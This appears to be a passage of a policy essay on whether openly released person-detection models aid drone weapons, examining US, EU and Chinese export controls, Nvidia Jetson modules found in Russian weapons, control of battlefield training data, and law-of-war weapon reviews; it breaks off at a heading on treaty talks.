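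Those remedies would have little effect on person detectors, which learn what people look like in general and can't identify individuals. Re-identification models are closer to what the paper discusses, because they are trained on many pictures of the same real people, often filmed as they crossed a campus. Data rules of the kind Khlaaf and colleagues propose could plausibly apply to those models.

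Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples complicate the comparison between open vision models and general models. These are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that help select targets in Gaza and that Khlaaf and colleagues argue have contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. The systems use personal information, and none is a foundation model. The gravest harm in the paper therefore comes from software that a state built for itself, and nothing in the paper connects that software to an openly released detector. Even a perfect policy on open vision models and general models would not have affected it.

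The paper is still right that surveillance and targeting deserve more attention than they get in the debate, but whether releasing a detector makes them worse is a separate question.

### What each kind of builder gains

For a state with a defence industry, open vision models save money and time, and their marginal risk is low. Russia has its own tools and Ukraine has millions of labelled battlefield images, so either could train a detector from scratch. Vision models have so far done more for these states than language models because they work better in the field. Language models may become as useful in headquarters, where a state can run open ones on its own servers and no provider can refuse it service. A poorer state with an army but few AI engineers gains more from both kinds of model, and its case probably deserves more study than it has received.

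Open vision models probably add the most to a volunteer workshop supplying an army at war. Its drones are cheap, the army provides explosives, and soldiers test each version within days, but it has no research department, and a published detector replaces part of one. Even here the evidence is mixed, since the Molniya, the most successful weapon from Russia's garages, was guided by contrast tracking, which needs no trained model. Coding agents have also changed the balance. Until about 2025 the free detector was likely the bigger help, because connecting it to a drone still took a competent programmer and no general model could fully replace one. By late 2026 a workshop short of programmers probably gains more from a coding agent, though one short of training data still gains more from the detector.

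An armed group away from a major front currently gains little from either open vision models or general models, since it has little reason to automate. If that changes, it is more likely to use a ready-made module than a downloaded model. Groups that do try to build their own guidance will first be held back by a lack of software skills, so general models would help them more than detectors would. This has one advantage for defenders, because the provider of a hosted model can notice such a group and refuse to help it, as happened with the Yemeni cell. A group can avoid this by switching to an open-weight model, but it gives up some capability.

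For a lone individual, the hard parts of building a weapon lie outside the software. In *The ungoverned sky*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) found that violent plots involving drones have risen sharply over five years among domestic extremists. They list "AI-assisted navigation", 3D printing and open design files among the easily available technologies that are lowering barriers. None of these depends on a person detector, and an attacker who can see his target through a camera doesn't need one. A general model could in principle help him with more of the task, which is why refusal by hosted providers matters most for this kind of builder. An open detector does make it easy for one person to have a drone follow somebody, as the engineers who built a chasing drone in a few hours showed. That requires no explosives, so the added risk from detectors in private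 hands is probably greater for stalking and harassment than for armed attack.

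## Export controls and the exclusion for published software

When civilian parts turn up in foreign weapons, governments usually respond with export controls. These controls work fairly well on products shipped from a seller to a buyer, such as chips, machine tools and closed software. They do very little about a publicly released person detector, because the ordinary controls in the United States and the European Union exempt published software. Regulators have tried several times to control software that spreads by download, and those attempts are the best evidence on whether detectors could be controlled.

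### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules on dual-use goods. Whether an exporter needs a BIS licence for a transaction depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List in which every entry has a code and a technical description. The letter D in a code marks software, and E marks technology, meaning the information needed to develop, make or use something. Anything that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with EAR99 items.

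If an American company sells a closed person detector built to order, the detector is almost certainly EAR99, because no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. The company can sell it to a supermarket chain in Brazil without a licence. It can't sell it to a Russian drone factory, because BIS requires a licence for practically anything sent to a Russian military user and would almost certainly refuse one.

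### What counts as published

These controls apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Section 734.7 excludes unclassified software or technology from the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, gives examples including open libraries, conferences anyone can attend, and posting on a public website.

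A published file is outside the export regulations entirely, so the rules on military users, the Entity List and the end-use rules don't apply to it. If it were classified as EAR99, the rules on military users would still apply. Ultralytics therefore needs no licence to post YOLO26, even though a Russian drone factory can download it.

The exclusion covers both software and technology, so it doesn't matter here which of the two a weights file is. It matters more whether the release restricts further dissemination. A licence that forbids military use limits what people do with a file, not whether they pass it on, so the file probably still counts as published. A model that goes only to vetted applicants who promise not to share it probably does not. Oddly, a developer who vets downloaders this way can take on export duties that a developer who releases a model to anyone avoids.

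Other countries have much the same exemption. Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Its general notes on software and technology exempt anything "in the public domain", which it defines in nearly the same words as the American rule, and the EU copies those notes into its own list. Members change the lists only by consensus, and Russia is a member, so adding a common entry on person detectors would need Russia's agreement.

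Military items fall under a separate American regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. The ITAR also exempts information in the public domain, but the department has long held that an author needs its approval before putting controlled technical data there. Publishing can therefore violate the ITAR, whereas under the EAR it ends the control. The ITAR covers software written to steer a particular missile, but a general person detector falls well outside it.

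### Encryption source code

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption algorithm he had written. The department then treated strong encryption as a munition and told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995. Four years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking.

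The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case set no binding precedent.

By 2000 the government had moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and written an exception into the exclusion for published software, so that posted encryption software stayed under control. From January of that year, an author could post encryption source code after emailing the government its web address. In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the email requirement for standard cryptography in *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). The exception remains in section 734.7(b), but it no longer imposes any requirement on most posted encryption source code.

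The 1990s rules also covered code on disks but not in books, which shows how hard it is to control a file by its format. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an email encryption program, printed its source code in books and shipped them abroad, and volunteers in Norway scanned the pages back into a computer. A small detector could be exported the same way. At four characters per parameter and 5,000 characters per page, the smallest YOLO26 would fill about 1,900 pages.

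### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control the systems that create, deliver and command "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or take over its operation. They were thinking of companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, and they tried to be careful by leaving the programs themselves off the control list.

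The EU put the entry into force at the end of 2014. BIS published a draft in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Security researchers build attack tools to test defences and send each other working exploits to get flaws fixed, and they pointed out that many of them would have to apply for licences under the draft. BIS withdrew it. In 2017 the Wassenaar states added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and remains in force with a broad exception for defensive work.

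The drafters had described the tools by what they did, and a defender's tool does the same thing as an attacker's. The problem is worse for person detection, because the two sides may run the identical file. Even the final control does not apply to attack tools posted publicly, because the exclusion for published software still covers them.

### Gun files

Files for 3D-printable guns are the one recent case in which the US government has brought a kind of posted file back under export control. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

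Years of litigation followed. In January 2020 the State Department transferred control of most ordinary firearms to Commerce. BIS said its rule "does not deregulate the transferred items", but under the EAR anyone could have freed a gun file from control by posting it. BIS therefore added paragraph (c) to section 734.7, which keeps some posted files under control. A court order delayed the transfer of these files until 26 May 2021, when, according to the Federal Register (2021), the Ninth Circuit's mandate let the State Department's whole rule take effect. Licence applications for them have gone to Commerce since then.

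The paragraph covers only software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under four named entries on the control list. The software or technology must be posted on the internet in an electronic format and be ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The paragraph doesn't cover a paper blueprint, and it probably doesn't cover a design file that needs substantial work before a machine can use it.

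BIS amended the paragraph in April 2024, and it was still in force in August 2026. It has been legally workable so far, but its practical effect is doubtful. Because it governs exports, Americans may still share the files with each other within the United States, but anyone who uploads them has to keep foreigners out. Copies made before the rule are still circulating, often on sites outside American reach.

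### Software that finds objects in aerial pictures

The closest that an export rule has come to object detection is an American control of January 2020 on software for analysing geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and 3D scans of the ground. BIS used a temporary category for items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage. To fall under the control, software had to be specially designed for training a neural network on such imagery, and BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* lists four further features, all of them required:

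1. A graphical interface lets the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
2. The software evens out the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, the type behind most detectors, to find the object.
4. The trained network finds the object by matching its rotational pattern with patterns in the imagery.

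The original BIS rule required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, unless the shipment was to or for the US government. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) called the scope "highly circumscribed", but advised companies that automatically identify objects in aerial pictures to check whether the rule covered them.

The BIS control on geospatial imagery software wouldn't have covered a YOLO model, because it applied to software for training networks, not to trained weights. The Ultralytics training software wouldn't have been covered either, because it is not specially designed for geospatial imagery. Anyone could also have removed a program from the control by posting it publicly, because BIS wrote no equivalent of the paragraph that keeps certain gun files controlled even after they are posted online. Russia's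 state-built Platform-GNS, with its graphical interface and aerial version, resembles the controlled software much more closely, but American export law can't stop Russians from writing their own software.

The temporary category runs for a year at a time. BIS extended the control in January 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), and again in January 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*. The table gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99 unless BIS reissues or reclassifies it, and records neither action. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* shows the same date and no amendment since January 2022. The control has therefore almost certainly lapsed, but its text remains in the regulations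 and could easily be mistaken for current law.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also created 4E091, the first U.S. export control list entry for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

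Open weights remained exempt from the controls because a note to the entry, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, excluded any model already "published" under section 734.7. The security guidelines for data centres in AGORA's text of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) end by stating that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". BIS was worried about theft and undisclosed transfers, and it let developers decide whether to publish.

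The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) cited a British government estimate that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. With a gap that small, the control would have covered little more than the latest generation of closed models.

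The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". The rescission also removed the rule's entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. As of December 2026, the American control list has no entry for model weights, open or closed.

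### Why a compute threshold misses detectors

Even if the 2025 rule had covered open weights, it would have missed every person detector by a very wide margin. A rough estimate of a detector's training compute needs only published figures:

operations per image × number of images × passes through them × 3

The factor of three arises because, in training, processing an image takes one unit of compute and working out how to change each weight takes about two more.

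A large detector needs about 195 billion operations per image. The COCO training set has about 118,000 images, and 600 passes through it is a long training run. That gives

195 × 10^9 × 118,000 × 600 × 3 ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 operations,

which is about 2.4 million times below 10^26. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and any earlier training on other pictures, but a hundred runs of the same size would still come to only 4 × 10^21, or 24,000 times below the line. Fine-tuning takes far less. Teaching the same detector to find ripe tomatoes, with 10,000 pictures and 100 passes, takes about 6 × 10^17 operations.

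Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of 10^19 operations would cover the large detector, but a single data-centre chip that sustains 10^14 operations per second reaches that total in a little over a day. The rule would also cover a great deal of student work, medical imaging and language research, and the tomato detector would still be well under the threshold.

Compute thresholds assume that a model trained with more compute can do more things. Training compute is a reasonable proxy for the breadth of a general model, but it is almost no guide to the military value of a detector, which does one thing and needs little compute to do it well. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold and presumes that a general model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning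 towards the total, but a detector's total is so small that this makes no difference.

### Control by letter

BIS can require a licence for a model that isn't on its control list. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and access to them by any foreign person, including Anthropic employees.

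*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic then switched the models off for everybody because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. The government later withdrew the requirement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for treating access to Fable as an export was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who prompts the model never receives its weights, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems to fit Ultralytics much better than Anthropic, which sells access to its models but has not published the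 weights.

For a downloadable model, by contrast, it is easy to say what counts as an export, because sending somebody the weights is plainly a transfer of the model itself. But an export control cannot recall weights that have already been published. The letter to Anthropic worked because one company held the only authorised copies and could turn them off. A letter to Ultralytics about YOLOv5 could at most stop the company from distributing it. Lawfare reports that the day after Anthropic received its letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, under a permissive licence.

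### Proposals in 2026

This year's debate in Washington over open weights has been about large language models, mostly Chinese ones. Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. The administration had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

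Putting a company on the Entity List has little effect on downloads of its models, because the listing restricts what others may send to the company, not what the company publishes. Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision firm, has been on the list since 2019 because of its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2021 it released YOLOX, a well-regarded family of object detectors that can detect people, and anyone can still download it.

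The White House's voluntary system for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open weights (Tech Brew, *The White House sets open weights free*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covers a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

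In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the select committee on China into Chinese open-weight models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models American organisations already run. These recommendations concern imports rather than exports, and none is specific to vision models.

### Rules on use and assistance

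End-use rules look more promising for detectors because they depend on intended use rather than technical description. Part 744 of the EAR forbids supplying unlisted items for certain purposes if the exporter knows of the purpose, and a warning can be enough to create that knowledge. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on the risks of letting others use American chips to train Chinese models, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that such guidance can trigger licence requirements for goods that otherwise need none.

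One of these rules covers drones for certain countries, including Russia, that can fly at least 300 kilometres. It covers the Shahed but not short-range attack drones such as the Molniya. Even for long-range drones, the rule applies only to items subject to the EAR, and a published detector isn't one.

Section 744.6 also bars Americans from supporting some foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence work, even when they supply nothing controlled. The ITAR separately requires approval for "defence services", which include helping foreigners design or produce military equipment, and the State Department has not accepted that help is exempt because it uses public information. An American engineer could therefore break the law by fine-tuning a public detector for a foreign missile maker, even though anyone may legally download that detector. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending its own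 assistance rule to ordinary foreign military users, and also proposed adding facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance to its control list. It had finalised neither proposal by mid-2025.

#### The EU's catch-all and surveillance clauses

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) defines exports to include making software available electronically to people outside the Union, so an upload can count as an export. Its control list exempts software in the public domain, as the Wassenaar notes do.

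Article 4 is a catch-all for items that are not on the list. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs an authorisation because an item may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo, such as Russia. An exporter who already knows of such a use has to report it. The public-domain notes apply to entries on the list, and Article 4 does not repeat them. Read literally, it could therefore let an authority tell a European developer that a freely downloadable detector needs an authorisation. That would be an aggressive use of a clause written for exports to a known buyer in a known country, since a public upload has neither. Still, European law leaves slightly more room to control published models than American law does.

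Article 5, the regulation's human-rights clause, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The items must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. A person detector almost certainly doesn't fit that description. Re-identification software might, if a company builds it to search stored video for one individual without that person's knowledge. Similarly, Commission guidelines of October 2024 don't treat facial recognition as cyber-surveillance by default but may include it when it analyses stored images. They exclude ordinary cameras that film public places. The clause could therefore apply to a finished search product that a European company sells to a police force, but probably not to the research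 model inside it.

#### China

China controls dual-use goods under its Export Control Law of 2020, which has its own catch-all for unlisted items that exporters know, or should know, could threaten national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Its drone rules mostly cover hardware. Since September 2024, exporters may not ship any civilian drone, listed or not, if they know it is for military use. A separate catalogue restricts transfers of certain technologies. In 2020 China added speech interfaces and personalised recommendation systems to it, but not person detection.

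Chinese companies and universities have published some of the most widely used detectors and trackers, and Beijing has so far encouraged open releases. That may be changing for the strongest general models. In July, Uren described reports that Beijing was weighing export limits on new open-weight models, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that China had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced ones. If China adopts such limits, it will presumably aim them at models it sees as dangerous or strategically valuable, and small detectors are not dangerous or valuable in the same way.

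### Could a gun-file rule be written for detectors?

Section 734.7 already has two exceptions, so adding a third would take one paragraph. The trouble is in what the paragraph would describe.

The gun-file paragraph depends on firearms entries that were already on the control list, but the list has no entry for person detectors. If BIS only removed person detectors from the published exclusion, they would become EAR99 items, which can still be exported to most places without a licence. Because an upload is available everywhere at once, including to embargoed countries and listed companies, posting a model could become illegal even though selling the same file to most buyers would remain legal. To make the rule coherent, BIS would also have to create a list entry.

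A control-list entry for weights that detect people in images would cover the standard YOLO models, pedestrian-detection research, and the free models that rescue teams run on their drones. The gun-file paragraph affects fewer unrelated uses because a file that prints a pistol receiver makes essentially one product, while person detection has thousands of uses and nothing in the weights distinguishes them.

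An export-control entry for models trained to recognise soldiers or weapons would leave most civilian users unaffected, but it would restrict VFRAME's submunition detector and affect investigators who search online video for evidence of war crimes. It would not cover general detectors, which a builder can fine-tune privately. The Russian freelance team and the Ukrainian companies in earlier sections trained their own models, so they did not need a published soldier detector.

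BIS could instead copy the geospatial rule and cover only software specially designed to guide weapons. That would be easy to defend but would affect almost nothing, since people who build such software rarely publish it. The ITAR would already cover much of it.

#### Legal objections

Requiring a licence to publish speech is a prior restraint, which is the argument on which Bernstein won in 1999. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. That would mean quick licensing decisions and easy access to a court.

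Weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's source code, because programmers read source code to learn how an algorithm works, while reading 55 million numbers teaches them little. A rule that covered only weights might therefore survive a free-speech challenge. But it would miss developers who, like VFRAME, start from the published design and training software, and extending the rule to that material would raise the stronger speech claim.

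When the government identifies an emerging technology to control, the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, requires it to consider whether the technology is being developed abroad, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. Good person detectors come from China, Europe and elsewhere, and older ones are already widely available, so these criteria would probably also count against the rule.

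#### Practical objections

Anyone posting a controlled model would have to know who was downloading it. Just Security argues that requiring developers of open models to check their customers destroys the core of open access. Anthropic could not check its customers quickly enough in June, even with accounts, payment details and a large legal staff.

The volume of downloads is also far more than any licensing office could handle. In the early 2020s, BIS processed roughly 40,000 licence applications a year. The Ultralytics package is downloaded about 170,000 times a day from the main Python repository alone, according to pepy.tech. Most of the people downloading it would fall under some general exception, but someone would still have to write the exception and check that it applied.

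An encryption-style notification rule would avoid most of this. A developer could post freely after sending the government the model's address and a list of what it detects. The burden would be small, but so would the benefit, since investigators can already download public models to compare with a recovered drone's software. The rule might help the government learn what people are releasing. That fits NTIA's recommendation for large open models, which was to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds of risk, and change policy only if it crosses them.

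For vision models, one sensible threshold for export controls would be a capability that existing detectors lack, such as reliably finding partly hidden people from 120 metres up. A rule could still protect that capability, provided that the developer was in a country that applied the rule and the rule was in force before the model was uploaded.

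## Controls on onboard computers, battlefield data and the finished weapon

Nobody can withdraw a detector once it is published, but a drone that uses one still needs a computer to run it, and the detector usually works badly without training images from the places where the drone will fly. The finished weapon is also subject to the law of war, whatever software it contains. Rules on computers, data and weapons avoid a problem with export controls on the models themselves, which have to define what makes a model dangerous.

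### Onboard computers

The Jetson Orin, the Nvidia computer that Ukrainian investigators keep finding in Russian weapons, is an ordinary commercial product that robot makers, universities and hobbyists buy from resellers. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter article. The Insider reports that after the New York Times showed Nvidia photographs of recovered modules in August 2026, the company denied selling them in Russia. It also said that third-party resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each unit. That is believable, because a distributor can sell to a robotics shop, which sells to a trading company, which need not tell anyone where the module goes next.

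The best public evidence that the supply continues is a module from the S-71M cruise missile marked March 2025, three years after the main Western restrictions on Russia. Ukrainian intelligence announced the find on 12 August 2026, so the module went from factory to missile in at most about 17 months. Russia is therefore not just using up prewar stock.

US officials have named China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points for goods headed to prohibited buyers. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. CSIS identified 705 AI-relevant processors, memory components and sensors in Russian unmanned systems, and Chinese firms supplied under 9% of them. American firms made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. The 60% and the 9% cover different sets of parts, so the comparison is rough, but China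 seems to matter much more as a route than as a manufacturer.

It is easy to read too much into these counts. CSIS assigns a part to the country where its maker has its headquarters, and American chip companies make many of their chips in Asia, so some of these parts may never have passed through the United States. Drones without AI also contain memory chips, so the 705 components are not evidence of 705 AI weapons. In mid-November, Jackson found only nine Nvidia records among the 6,377 in Ukraine's public database of recovered parts, spread across seven kinds of drone and missile. Each record describes a component but doesn't count how many Russia has used, so nine records could represent a few dozen modules or many thousands.

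#### Why the module is easy to buy

BIS's main control on AI chips uses a score called total processing performance. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers for the most powerful Orin module, which gives a score of at most

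275 × 8 = 2,200.

The smaller modules score a few hundred. A trader in Shenzhen can therefore generally buy Jetsons without an American licence, and the violation occurs only when they are resold to Russia, by which time no American company is involved. If BIS lowered the threshold enough to cover the Orin, it would also cover many gaming graphics cards.

#### Price, delay and design

Export controls can still help if they make a part dearer, slower to get or so unreliable in supply that engineers design around it.

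Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by almost 90% between 2021 and 2024, compared with roughly 10% for other destinations. How far that applies to a Jetson module is a guess. If smuggling added $400 to each module, that would be 8% of the price of a $5,000 Molniya with good optics, but more than the entire price of one of the first Molniyas, at $300. Higher module prices would probably keep recognition software off the cheapest drones but hardly affect the expensive ones.

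Delay does not seem to have mattered much. By the Institute for the Study of War's count, Russia was launching 30 to 50 self-targeting drones a day in mid-2025. If each carried one Jetson module, Russia was using 900 to 1,500 a month for tests alone, few enough to fit in the back of a van.

Russia has made little progress in designing its own drone components. CSIS describes a draft Russian strategy for unmanned aviation that would replace foreign flight controllers, electronics and navigation modules with domestic ones. Chinese firms are not among the top suppliers of onboard computers in recovered drones, so Russian engineers have mostly stayed with Western processors. One reason may be the work involved in switching. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) notes that a company leaving Jetson would have to revise its software, optimise its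 models again and retest them, and that Chinese alternatives may be slower. The article is about robot makers, but a drone workshop would have to do the same work. Tighter controls could plausibly delay Russian developers by some months, but would not stop them, because small detectors also run on hobbyist boards.

#### Washington since August 2026

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia brought the Jetson to the attention of Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company monitors where its products go (IANS, *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*, 2026). Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. By then the main subject was data-centre chips reaching China, including Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed (introduction to Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO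 Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

EconoTimes, a small financial news site, reported on 30 November that officials were considering export rules for the Jetson line, including the Nano and Orin, but had not decided which models to cover, if any. The report concerns robotics and does not mention Russian weapons. If the rule were a licence requirement aimed at Chinese robot companies, smugglers could still buy Jetsons in other countries unless it also covered distributors there.

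Another idea is to make chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require this for chips already under the advanced-chip controls, which do not cover the Jetson. Location reporting would also suit the Jetson badly because, unlike a data-centre chip, which stays on a network, a module in a drone may never connect to one after its owner has loaded the software.

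More modest measures fit the problem better. Ukraine already publishes the markings on recovered modules. If Nvidia and its distributors recorded the first buyer of each serial number, investigators could trace a module at least that far, and BIS could add resellers that repeatedly offend to its Entity List. New trading companies would replace them, but buyers would lose time and money with each replacement.

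### Battlefield data

A model is no longer scarce once someone publishes it, but access to useful footage from the front can still be restricted after a leak. Older video becomes less useful each time camouflage or decoys change, so whoever controls the cameras can deny others useful footage by withholding new recordings.

Labelling video also takes work, but getting access to the video is harder. At the rate Ultralytics estimates for drawing boxes, the 5 million annotated frames in Ukraine's Avengers Labs would have taken one person up to 2,500 working days, or about ten years. A ministry or a medium-sized company could afford that.

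The armies themselves hold most of it, and drone companies keep what their own customers send back.

Ukraine shares its combat data on terms similar to those of a hosted AI model. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allied governments and companies could train models on the data through a platform that keeps the underlying databases closed. The ministry can therefore see who is training which models and can refuse access. But once a trained model leaves the platform, Ukraine's control depends on contracts and on the developer's need for newer footage, which may well give Ukraine more control than the contracts do.

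Other footage is already going to foreign companies. Enabled Intelligence, an American firm that labels data for defence customers, is set to use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to train AI drones, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. At 25 frames a second, that is 45 billion frames, or about 9,000 for every annotated frame in Avengers Labs. Most will be nearly identical to their neighbours or show empty fields, so the number of hours overstates how much a model can learn from them. If the company holds its own copy, Ukraine has also given up more control than it does by sharing data through the platform.

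#### Where scarcity fails

Detectors for some targets can be trained without battlefield footage. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues examined Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that anyone could download. It is named after the Chinese term for Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships. The dataset has only about 600 pictures, but its makers marked individual parts of American and allied destroyers, such as radars and missile launchers, instead of drawing one box around the hull as in an ordinary ship dataset. The researchers trained a standard detector on it to judge what others could do with the same data.

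The Zhousidun dataset doesn't prove that China's navy uses such a model, and a few hundred pictures would be a weak basis for a weapon. It does show that labels can turn public photographs into something of military interest. Destroyers are large, come in few designs and are often photographed, so a rule on battlefield data would not have covered Zhousidun. VFRAME's submunition detector, trained largely on artificial images, is a similar humanitarian example. Rigid objects of known shape are easy to imitate, much easier than a man under a camouflage net.

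Data controls would also do little to stop people from training detectors for the general class "person", because researchers have already published large sets of ordinary street photographs and several sets of people filmed from drones. The footage the armies withhold shows the hard cases, in which public detectors fail.

Publishing Zhousidun helped the ships' owners in one way, because it let American researchers study the dataset and measure how well a detector trained on it performed. If hosting sites removed every such dataset, the people who made them would still have their copies and defenders would know less.

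### Rules on the finished weapon

The law of war already governs the use of a drone with a person detector. Whoever uses it has to distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. These duties apply whatever software the drone runs, and a commander cannot delegate them to a machine.

#### The duty to review new weapons

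Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The duty to review new weapons has weak points that vision software makes worse. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and only around twenty are publicly known to have a formal procedure. Reviewers also need to know how often the software will be wrong in use, which benchmark scores don't show. If an army approves a drone and a month later loads a model trained on new footage, it has arguably changed how the weapon selects its targets. Lawyers broadly agree that a significant modification calls for a new review, but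 they have no settled test for when a new set of weights is significant.

#### National rules in the United States and Ukraine

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, although people often cite it as doing so. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that an operator has selected, are generally exempt from the senior review. Terminal guidance of the kind now common in Ukraine falls in that category.

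The directive binds the department and, through contracts, its suppliers. It gives outsiders no rights, and the department can change it without Congress.

The state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, but that the country has no official framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of a drone that chose its own targets in strikes on Crimea. Perhaps the ministry treats tests differently or makes exceptions for weapons that are promising enough. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine.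 That worry is fair when software fills a screen with suggested targets, but less so when a pilot finds a truck himself and locks the software onto it.

#### The treaty talks

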